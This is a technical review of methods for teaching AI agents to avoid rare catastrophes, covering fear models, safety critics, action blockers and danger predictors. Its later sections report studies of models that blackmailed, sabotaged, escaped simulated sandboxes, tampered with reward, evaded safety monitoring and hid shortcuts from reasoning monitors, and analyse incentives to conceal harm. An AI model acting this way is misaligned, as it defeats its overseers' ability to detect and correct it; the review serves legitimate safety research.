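A model that is already safe gives the proposal little to learn from. If the proposal starts as a copy of an agent that deletes `data` once in a million times, it deletes `data` just as rarely, so training may never include a deletion and the low reward it earns. RePULSe amplifies failures that the proposal can already find, but has no special way to find the first one. A developer could perhaps start the proposal with handwritten examples of harmful actions, though these experiments didn't test that.

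The reward model also determines what the proposal tends to produce. The proposal learned to comply with harmful requests, but on ordinary prompts it tended towards nonsense. When asked about the benefits of drinking water, the Llama proposal listed metals, including lead and mercury. Accidental deletions happen during ordinary tasks, so an agent's reward would have to score real damage far below incompetence, or the proposal would mostly produce bad code.

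A proposal model that worked well for a capable agent would itself be dangerous, because its training rewards harmful behaviour. Zhao and colleagues warn that it could do serious harm if someone stole, leaked or misused it. The danger may lessen as the main model improves, because the proposal model then generally produces fewer bad outputs too. But a developer who keeps the proposal model, or saves earlier copies, still has to guard them.

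## Can a learned predictor of danger warn the agent earlier?

When an agent deletes a database, training either applies the penalty at a single step or spreads it evenly over the whole rollout. Neither method shows which earlier steps made the deletion likely. To identify such steps, the developer can train a danger model on the few recorded catastrophes so that it recognises the situations that came before them. The agent then gets a penalty that grows as it approaches a similar situation.

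A danger model still needs examples of catastrophes, but it learns more from each one. A single deletion can provide labels for the five or twenty steps before it, and the developer can keep those labels permanently.

### Intrinsic fear

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first posted in 2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues wanted to stop agents from forgetting their worst mistakes. They worked with deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A DQN trains on a store of past experience, and once the agent avoids a catastrophe, examples of it become a tiny share of that store. Updates on the other examples keep changing the shared weights, and the network may eventually give the fatal action a high value again. The agent then repeats the catastrophe,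 relearns to avoid it and forgets again.

Their remedy works as follows:

1. When a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm saves the $k$ states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode in a safe buffer. The number $k$ is the fear radius.
2. A second network, the fear model $F$, learns to tell the two apart. Half its training examples come from each buffer, so it keeps seeing old catastrophes however rare they have become.
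3. The algorithm subtracts the fear model's output, multiplied by a fear factor $\lambda$, from the value that the DQN is learning to predict.

Leaving out the usual discount on future reward, the new learning target is

$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the state the action leads to.

Suppose a coding agent is clearing temporary files. Finishing safely earns 1, deleting the user's home folder costs 1, and other steps earn nothing. The fear factor is 0.5. These five steps end in the deletion:

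| Step | Action | Fear model's output | Ordinary target | Target with fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the folders | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Read the configuration file | 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Copy an empty path from it | 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Write a script that deletes whatever is at that path | 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Run the script | 1.0 | −1 | −1.50 |

These numbers leave out fear penalties from later steps. The ordinary target stays at 1 until the last step because Q-learning assumes that the agent will choose the best action from then on, and the agent could still stop at step 4. With the fear penalty, writing the script has a target of 0.60. If checking the path instead leads to a state with an output of 0.1, that action has a target of 0.95, so the agent learns to check before it is about to do harm. With a radius of five, all five states have the label 1 in training. Their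 outputs differ because safe rollouts also contain many folder listings but hardly any scripts with an empty path.

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on two toy problems. In the first, a player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it walks off the edge. A standard DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but later began always walking towards the edge. With the method's radius set to 5 and its fear factor to 40, every agent stopped dying within 14 runs. In the second problem, the agent balances a pole on a cart. A radius of 5 sometimes failed because the fear model's warning came too late to keep the pole from falling. A radius of 20 worked better.

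The results were more mixed on three Atari games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe. Adding the fear model raised the score in all three. It also reduced the number of deaths in Asteroids, but the death rate in Seaquest stayed about the same, perhaps because the agent gave up lives to score points. In Freeway, the standard DQN never scored within the time limit, while the DQN with a fear model learned quickly. This is better evidence of faster learning than of improved safety. On the toy problems, training the DQN more often on its past catastrophes, without a fear model, did not help.

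Lipton and colleagues also proved that, with rewards between 0 and 1, fear lowers the average reward per step by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of time that the best policy spends in danger states. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the loss is at most 0.005. But a coding agent can't always avoid danger states, because whenever it is asked to clear a folder, a single wrong path could cause a catastrophe.

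In group-relative training, a danger score could provide a signal even when every attempt is safe. Suppose one of eight equally successful attempts came close to disaster and has a danger score of 0.8, while the others score 0.1. After the usual normalisation, the near miss gets an advantage of −2.65. An attempt that scored 0.11 when the others scored 0.10 would get the same advantage, so random error in the danger model could count as much as a real near miss.

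### A human who blocks harmful actions

An agent that learns from penalties has to cause at least one catastrophe first. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent even the first one. A human watched the agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about 4.5 hours and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. The agent received a penalty for the attempt. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate the human's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. The researchers chose its threshold to let no catastrophe through, accepting some false alarms.

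In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden area at the bottom of the screen.

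In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which can happen in many more ways. The Blocker reduced deaths fifty-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version failed after 16 million frames. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level and collect more points, so the agent could earn more reward through deaths that the Blocker missed. It learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker let through a twentieth as many deaths.

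Human labour is the main obstacle to using this scheme for rare catastrophes. The time required is the time per label, multiplied by the number of steps per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the classifier needs. For Pong this was

$$0.8\text{ seconds}\times166\times120\approx4.4\text{ hours}.$$

The ratio was as low as 166 only because the untrained agent kept attempting the catastrophe. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, it made about one attempt in 100,000 steps. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. All the catastrophes in their experiments could also be avoided at the last moment, so the human didn't need to anticipate them. If an agent misread a configuration file and this led to a deletion much later, the human would find the mistake much harder to spot.

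Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to reduce the number of examples needed. Their agent compares its recent views with a few stored sequences that show how another agent came to harm, and its fear increases the more similar they are. It learned to avoid fatal states without entering them first, although only in one small simulated environment. Changing the threshold for fear produced behaviour that the researchers compared to anxiety disorders.

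### Forgetting, measured in Pong

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a penalty for catastrophes but had no Blocker. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in the rest of the game, yet the catastrophes never stopped. To find out why, they counted how often the Pong agent under the Blocker's protection still attempted the forbidden move. These are the attempts per game:

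| How the agent chooses actions | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random from its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Always taking the most likely action helped only when learning was off, so unlucky random choices were not the cause. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. This is strong evidence of forgetting, at least in the small networks of the time. Users of a language model don't face a continuing cycle of forgetting and relearning, because the developer releases a fixed copy, but further training on other tasks before release can still make the model gradually forget an earlier lesson.

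### Safety critics

A fear model treats everything within a fixed radius as dangerous and everything outside it as safe. A safety critic instead estimates the probability of a future catastrophe for each state and action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, and Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one with essentially the same update:

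$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\leftarrow c(s)+(1-c(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\right].$$

Here $c(s)$ is 1 if the state is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is the action the policy takes next. A catastrophe therefore has a risk of 1, and any other state gets its risk from the state that follows it. The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, lowers the risk when the catastrophe is further away. If $\gamma=0.9$, an action that is certain to end in a catastrophe five steps later has a risk of 0.59, and an action certain to end in one twenty steps later has a risk of 0.12.

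Srinivasan and colleagues first let a simulated robot fail in a practice environment, where failures are acceptable, and trained a critic there to predict failures. The critic then blocked risky actions while the robot learned a harder task. With the critic, a four-legged robot learning to run faster fell in about 5% of attempts, a third of the rate without it. A robot hand rotating a cube also dropped it less often, but it became overcautious and performed worse than a hand without the critic.

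A critic trained on very few catastrophes is least reliable in dangerous situations. If ten catastrophes occur in a million recorded steps, a critic that rates every action as safe would have almost no average error. In a dangerous situation unlike any of the ten, the critic will probably underestimate the danger because it bases its estimate on the safe steps it has seen. An agent in training also learns to take rewarding actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe, as the Road Runner agent did with the Blocker. The safety proof by Srinivasan and colleagues assumes that the practice data cover every state and action the agent meets later, and they left unfamiliar cases as an open problem.

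Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, responded by making the critic pessimistic. They added a term to its training loss,

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q_{\text{risk}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[Q_{\text{risk}}]\right),$$

which lowers the estimated risk of recorded actions and raises it for actions that the current policy favours. Actions with little data behind them therefore look dangerous until experience shows otherwise. This cut failures by up to half compared with earlier methods on simulated robots. Some failures remained even when the permitted failure rate was zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Pessimism about the unfamiliar would also be expensive for a coding agent, which constantly writes commands that appear in no record.

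### Penalise, block or hand over

When a danger model gives a warning, the developer can penalise the agent, block the action or hand control to a separate recovery policy. *Recovery RL* compared these responses using the same critic and recorded violations. Its recovery policy's only objective is to reduce the estimated risk. It takes over when the agent's proposed action is too risky and returns control when the danger has passed.

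In six simulated tasks, handing control to the recovery policy produced 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and about three times as many on a real robot arm. The version that planned with a learned model of the environment did best on the hardest tasks, probably because planning made up for some of the critic's errors. On one of these tasks, 1,000 recorded steps were enough to prepare the critic and recovery policy, but performance fell sharply with fewer. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so it had failed to prevent it despite the critic's warning.

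The agent also has to learn from the times the recovery policy overrides it. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded the outcome of each override as if the agent's proposed action had caused it. Without this, the agent rarely completed its task because it kept proposing actions that the recovery policy would override.

Blocking suits a coding agent better than a robot, because a delete command does no harm if it is never run, while a robot that has begun to topple needs a rescue. Handing over control is useful when stopping halfway is dangerous, for example during a database transfer. If dangerous actions are penalised during training, the agent doesn't need the danger model afterwards. But it may still take a dangerous action if the reward outweighs the penalty, and it also learns the danger model's mistakes.

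### Danger models for language agents

A danger model for a language agent can start with far more knowledge than the Atari classifiers had, because language models learn about accidents such as deleted databases from their training text, without having to cause one. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that agents can often describe a risk in general terms but fail to recognise it in their own work or to act on it. A separate verifier that checked each proposed action made the agents significantly safer without making them less helpful, though it needed extra computation.

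*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) trained a model to predict danger one step further ahead. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and SafeMCP runs on the server that provides them. When the agent requests a tool call, SafeMCP predicts the resulting state and classifies it as safe, critical or unsafe. A state is critical if nothing has gone wrong yet but some available tool could now cause a disaster. SafeMCP blocks calls that it predicts will lead to unsafe states. It also hides tools that would be dangerous at the next step, so the agent can look for another way to finish the task.

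Training had three stages, starting from the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B:

1. The model learned to predict the next state and to identify later unsafe steps, using simulated rollouts that the researchers had altered to produce harm.
2. It imitated 2,000 worked examples, with equal numbers of safe, critical and unsafe cases.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for the correct classification and gave partial credit for a nearly correct list of tools to hide.

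The most relevant test is ToolEmu, whose 144 tasks include ambiguous instructions that can lead to accidental harm. With GPT-4o as the agent, SafeMCP raised the safety score from 0.42 to 0.99, while the share of tasks completed usefully fell only from 0.25 to 0.22. Another defence, RL-Guard, raised safety to 0.89 but reduced usefulness to 0.09. With GPT-4o-mini, SafeMCP's safety score was 0.98, but it was 0.80 without the first training stage and 0.84 without the third.

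These are impressive gains, but the training data used tools from the same simulated environments, and the agents were old models that completed few tasks even without a defence. On a benchmark with unfamiliar environments, the safety score rose from 31.2% to 77.6%, which still leaves many failures. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which SafeMCP failed to hide an email tool after an ambiguous search for a guest, but then blocked the email, which would have sent private access records to the wrong person.

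Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, adapted an idea close to the fear radius. Their small recurrent network, which updates a compact summary of the rollout at each step, learns from labels that fade with distance from the first hazardous action. The label for a step $j$ steps before the hazard is

$$e^{-(j-1)/\rho}.$$

With $\rho=2$, the labels going backwards start at 1, 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22, and they are zero beyond a chosen distance. A separate output predicts immediate harm. DreamGuard blocks the action if that output is high and pauses the agent if weaker evidence has built up over several steps. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long rollouts and took about 25 milliseconds per check. In a live test, its safety rate was 72.92%, and the agent kept 90.38% of its usefulness.

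A simpler predictor, *SafetyDrift* (2026), tracks how much data the agent has exposed, how powerful its tools have become and whether its actions are reversible. It uses these to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps. Only some kinds of task had a sharp point of no return, so when a warning is useful depends on the task.

The evidence that predictions make agents safer is less consistent than these results suggest. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents that received no prediction, agents that could consult one as advice, and agents whose actions a predictor could block. General language models made the predictions, so this was not a direct test of SafeMCP or DreamGuard. In simulated office and computer work, the scores out of 100 were:

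| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice | Safety, blocking | Task completion, no prediction | Task completion, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking improved safety for all four agents tested, while advice improved it for two and reduced it for the others. Agents that consulted the advice changed their action about nine times in ten, but at most a fifth of those changes made them safer. In household tasks, blocking raised the share of attempts that were both successful and confirmed safe from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it for the other three agents. In the computer tasks, blocking used 6.3 times as many tokens as running the agent without predictions. SafeMCP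 avoided most of this overhead by using a small model for its predictions.

Zhao and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the predictions, and some of the safety gains remained. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from making the agent reconsider, regardless of what is predicted. The predictors were also much worse at predicting violations several steps ahead than immediate ones, although early warning is the main reason to use them.

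### One catastrophe in 100,000 steps

Even an excellent danger model will usually be wrong when it gives a warning about something very rare. Suppose that one step in 100,000 is catastrophic, and a detector catches every such step but also gives a false alarm on 1% of safe steps. In 100,000 steps it gives one correct warning and about 1,000 false ones, so a warning has only a 0.1% chance of being right. The false-alarm rate has to fall a thousandfold before half the warnings are correct:

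| False-alarm rate | False alarms per catastrophe | Warnings that are correct | False alarms per 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9% | 0.02 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 50% | 0.002 |

Overall accuracy hides this problem. The detector with 1% false alarms is right on 99% of steps, while one that never warns is right on 99.999%. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that their predictors could have fairly high accuracy and still miss many of the risky steps, because most steps were safe.

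Training on balanced data also makes the scores misleading. A fear model trained on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states may give a state a score of 0.99, meaning odds of 99 to 1 that the state is dangerous. If only one state in 100,000 is dangerous, the true probability is about 99 in 100,000, or 0.1%. A developer can correct for this by choosing the threshold on ordinary safe rollouts, as Lin and colleagues do, but setting a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 this way takes at least about 100,000 safe examples.

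If training penalises the agent for every warning, 99.9% of the penalties fall on safe steps. When the false warnings follow a pattern, such as one at every delete command, the agent learns to avoid deleting anything.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how disruptive each one is. If each warning interrupts the user for a minute, a thousand warnings take about 17 hours of attention to prevent one catastrophe. That may be worthwhile to protect a company's database, but a user who has dismissed a thousand false warnings will probably dismiss the real one too. An automatic backup, or a second check of the path, is far less disruptive and doesn't depend on the user's patience.

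The developer can also run the detector only on actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions, payments and outgoing messages. If these make up one step in 100 and include all the catastrophes, the same 1% false-alarm rate produces about 10 false alarms per catastrophe instead of 1,000. The false-alarm rate may be higher on these actions, however, because a safe deletion looks much more like a catastrophic one than a file listing does.

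## Does an agent generalise from a few punished examples?

Developers can oversample hazards, write them into an agent's history or train a danger model on past accidents, but their examples will never cover every command or every company's systems. In cases they don't cover, the agent's behaviour depends on what it learned from the examples it saw.

Suppose an agent deletes a production database during training and gets a penalty. It might learn to avoid that particular command, to avoid deleting anything from databases, to avoid irreversible harm in general, or to avoid being caught. All of these produce the same behaviour in the original situation, so repeating it can't show which one the agent has learned. The developer needs tests where they lead to different behaviour:

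| Test | Avoids the command | Avoids database deletions | Avoids irreversible harm | Avoids being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different command would delete the same database | Deletes | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| The user asks for a disposable test database to be emptied with the same command | Refuses | Refuses | Empties it | Empties it |
| The agent is about to email every customer by mistake | Sends | Sends | Stops | Stops |
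| The original situation, with monitoring visibly switched off | Stops | Stops | Stops | Deletes |

The first three tests assume that the agent expects a monitor to notice any harm. The developer also has to run all four tests on a copy of the agent from before the penalty, because the agent may already have been careful with email. This earlier copy has to fail fairly often. If it fails once in a million attempts, no test of a practical size will show an improvement.

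### A familiar danger in a new place

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied a simple version of the problem in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. Their agents moved around a 5×5 grid with one goal cell and one lava cell. An agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 for touching the lava and got nothing if it ran out of time. The agents trained on a limited number of grids and then had a single attempt at each new one. Running out of time was an acceptable failure, but touching the lava was a catastrophe.

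Standard deep Q-networks still walked into lava on new grids after training on 1,000 different ones. Each network trained for a million episodes, or about 1,000 per grid, so these failures did not happen because lava was rare in training.

Training nine networks separately and averaging their estimates of each action's value reduced catastrophes significantly. In one example, an agent using a single network would have walked left into the lava, but the average of all nine was highest for a safe move. Adding a danger classifier, similar to the human-trained Blocker but trained on the agent's own recorded catastrophes, also reduced catastrophes significantly. If the classifier rated the agent's preferred action too dangerous, the agent tried its next choice, and the episode ended if no action passed. With more than 100 training grids, agents with the classifier reached the goal less often than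 agents without it, possibly because of false alarms.

The harder environment was CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, which ranged in size from 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five agents' choices barely reduced catastrophes compared with using one agent. They did not test a blocking classifier in CoinRun.

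Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference. In the grid, the catastrophe comes one step after the mistake. In CoinRun, the agent jumps, cannot change course in mid-air, and lands in the lava several steps later. Disagreement between the five agents' value estimates still helped to predict a catastrophe one step ahead, but it helped less at ten steps ahead, and less when the agents had trained on more levels.

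Language models start with far more information about danger than these small networks do, so they should need fewer examples to recognise it in a new setting. The timing problem still applies to coding agents, because an agent may misread a configuration file long before it deletes anything.

Varied training can help an agent to be careful in unfamiliar conditions. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) trained a set of networks to predict what would happen in many simulated environments. In a new environment, the agent either scored each plan by the worst half of its predicted outcomes or subtracted a penalty for the predicted chance of catastrophe. It had fewer catastrophic failures and higher rewards than competing methods in tasks such as driving a wider car or balancing a longer pole. However, the researchers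 had built the rule for being cautious into the planner, so only the ability to predict outcomes, and to recognise when predictions were uncertain, had to generalise.

### One bit of warning and a rule in words

A language model can also state what it has learned in words, which makes the lesson easier to inspect. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, introduced a method called EPO-Safe that works this way without changing the model's weights:

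1. The model starts with the instruction "Navigate to the target efficiently" and attempts a task several times.
2. After each attempt it learns its reward and which steps were dangerous. The warning is a single bit per step, with no reason and no measure of severity.
3. The model compares the attempts, guesses what caused the warnings and writes up to ten rules.
4. Those rules replace the old instruction in the next round.

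Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five puzzles from AI Safety Gridworlds and five office or programming scenarios with the same structure. In the database scenario, for example, the agent can overwrite the whole database structure in one step, which earns 2 extra points for speed but carries a hidden penalty of 10 for permanent data loss. The table gives Claude's median hidden score over three runs, after two rounds of revision. One comparison agent kept the original instruction, and another revised its rules using only the reward.

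| Environment | Fixed instruction | Reward alone | Reward and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects (pushing a box into a corner) | 38 | 35 | 43 |
| Off Switch (disabling an interruption) | 38 | 38 | 42 |
| Absent Supervisor | 17 | 17 | 25 |
| Boat Race | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky and Gold (an item that scrambles later actions) | −4 | 44 | 44 |
| Database migration | 37 | 38 | 46 |
| Deployment pipeline | 47 | 46 | 47 |
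| Compliance review | 15 | 39 | 39 |
| Ticket handling | −10 | −1 | 10 |
| Coding plugin | −8 | 43 | 43 |

The warnings helped after only a handful of attempts. In the three gridworlds where Gallego tried it, a single warning for the whole attempt eventually worked as well as a warning for each step.

Gallego also concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. The best evidence is Boat Race, where Claude began with proper laps and a hidden score of 20. In the run that Gallego describes in detail, the hidden score fell to 0 and then −10 as the model revised its rules. But the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the model wasn't giving up safety to get more reward. The comparison was also unfair to the reward-only agent. The agent was asked which attempts had triggered warnings, but its feedback always read "No safety warnings", even after a harmful attempt, so it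 was given false reassurance as well as less information. In four of the other environments, reflecting on reward alone improved the hidden score considerably. The experiment therefore shows that reflecting on reward alone can make agents less safe, but not that it usually does.

Gallego added false warnings at random to between 5% and 50% of safe steps. At 50%, Claude's hidden score fell by an average of 15% across the five gridworlds, but this average understates the damage in two of them. The score fell from 43 to 35 in Side Effects and from 41 to 17 in Absent Supervisor. An agent that always takes the harmful route gets these lower scores, so the warnings had stopped working altogether there. Two other gridworlds were unaffected. In Boat Race, the agent failed at a 5% false-alarm rate but recovered at higher rates, perhaps because it only began to distrust isolated warnings once there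 were many of them. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which are likely to be worse for rare harms because the rules cover only dangers the agent has experienced.

The written rules can also be narrow. In Off Switch, cell B is a button that stops people from interrupting the agent. Claude's rule was to avoid B because it was "a dangerous hazard". This produced the right behaviour in that puzzle, but the rule includes nothing about interruption, so an agent following it might press a similar button with a different label. Gallego did not test the rules in other environments. A developer could at least read this rule and correct it, which isn't possible with a lesson stored in a model's weights.

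### Examples that include reasons

Anthropic has tested which kinds of safety data change a model's behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. In the tests, an agent has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it took the harmful option, averaged over these three tests:

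| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining them and explaining the ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, training on about 10,000 examples of correct behaviour, in scenarios very similar to the tests, removed only a third of the failures. For the better examples in the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about its values while it wrote its responses, then deleted those instructions before training. The actions were equally safe in both datasets, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

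The advice data was the most efficient, although it looked least like the tests. In it, the user faced the dilemma, and the model had no tools and only gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, the failure rate was 19%.

Training directly on temptations like those in the tests also made the tests less informative, because it reduced failures on them but did not improve the results of a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained in other ways. The model trained on advice did better in the broader audit as well.

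Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to safety conversations produced a small but significant improvement, even though the tools were no use in those conversations. A superficial cue also affected behaviour in one sabotage test, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

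This is good evidence that explaining reasons can help an agent apply a lesson more broadly. It is weaker evidence about accidental deletions, because the tests concerned deliberate wrongdoing, the failures were common, and most of the training used supervised examples instead of penalties. An agent that can explain why data loss is serious may still misread a path. For accidents, the equivalent training might use examples that explain why the agent should check what a path contains before deleting it, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test this. Their tests also covered only a few kinds of misconduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in frontier agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

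### Cheating generalises too

Harmful behaviour learned on some tasks can also spread to others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes training a large model on 80 reinforcement-learning environments with exploitable graders. These were real environments where a model had already cheated during training or a review had found that cheating was possible.

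Anthropic then put the model into simulated scenarios, with another language model generating the results of its actions. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to other organisations. It tampered with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. To satisfy a grader, it gave advice on making bioweapons. In the cybersecurity simulations, it behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The difference from the earlier version is strong evidence that the 80 environments caused the change.

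Anthropic suspects that imperfect screening of its environments contributed to the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations that summer. It had seen no warning of them in its pre-release audits.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a smaller experiment. Training a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm raised its rate of successful cheating on seriously harmful tasks from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised the rate of cheating that required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and had similar structures, which probably made it easier for the cheating to generalise.

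These experiments don't establish that restraint would spread in the same way, from minor careless deletions to catastrophic ones. The models were learning to do something that earned reward across many tasks, whereas a penalty for carelessness has an effect only when the agent is careless.

### A small share of safety examples

A large training mix can therefore teach carelessness or cheating in far more tasks than it teaches caution. Suppose it contains 10,000 tasks, of which 100 are about safety and another 100 have graders that the agent can cheat. The agent attempts each task eight times. It already behaves safely in 99.9% of its attempts at the safety tasks, so the expected number of safety groups with any harmful attempt is

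$$100\times\left(1-0.999^8\right)\approx0.8.$$

In the exploitable tasks, suppose that half of the attempts cheat and succeed while the honest attempts fail. The expected number of groups containing both is

$$100\times\left(1-2\times0.5^8\right)\approx99.$$

The two kinds of task are equally common, but about 99 groups reinforce cheating and fewer than one penalises harm. Adding more of the same safety tasks would barely change this. The developer would do better to repair the graders or use safety tasks that the agent still fails.

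Repairing graders is a large job. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments, including broken tasks, incorrect settings and exploitable rewards. Some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

The 80-environment experiment doesn't show how much cheating would spoil a large mix, because Anthropic concentrated the flawed environments instead of diluting them among thousands of sound ones. A small amount of safety data can also have a large effect when it doesn't depend on the agent failing, as the 81 refusals did in Kang and colleagues' computer-use study. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning in environments about harmlessness. Months of training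 on programming tasks with flawed graders would be a harder test.

### Learning to avoid detection

Penalties can also teach an agent to hide what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

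In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. Penalising the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to mention them less often. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Anthropic also found that some of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning.

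The same thing can happen with any penalty that depends on detection. Let $h$ be the probability that the agent does harm, $d$ the probability that a detector notices it, and $C$ the penalty. The expected penalty is $Chd$, and its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla(Chd)=C\,(d\,\nabla h+h\,\nabla d).$$

Training can reduce the penalty by making harm less likely (the first part) or harder to detect (the second). A larger $C$ strengthens both.

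An agent has the strongest incentive to conceal a harmful action when the action also earns reward. Suppose a shortcut adds 1 to the reward but brings a penalty of 2 if the detector catches it. If the detector catches 80% of shortcuts, taking one changes the reward by an average of −0.6, so the agent should stop. But if the agent finds a version that the detector catches only 20% of the time, that version adds an average of 0.6, and training will reinforce it.

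The comparison with accidental deletions has limits. Google's penalty applied to what the model wrote, and a model can leave out a sentence more easily than it can hide a missing database from a program that checks for it. A mistaken deletion also usually earns no reward, so the agent gains nothing by finding a less visible way to do it. If deletions occur once in a million rollouts, the gradients toward avoiding them and toward hiding them are both tiny, so the agent has almost no opportunity to learn concealment. Prefills and oversampling make harm more common in training, which strengthens both the training signal to avoid harm and the incentive to hide it.

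If the grader learns of a deletion only from the agent's final report, an agent that has deleted files can avoid the penalty and get full reward by not mentioning it. The developer can avoid this by comparing the files before and after the rollout, applying the same penalty whether or not the agent reports the deletion, and giving some credit for reporting it.

Another approach uses detection without penalising the agent. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, let a model learn from cheating that a monitor detects, but confine those updates to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They used small models and simple monitors, and the method needs the bad behaviour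 to appear in training.

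## How can a one-in-a-million failure rate be measured?

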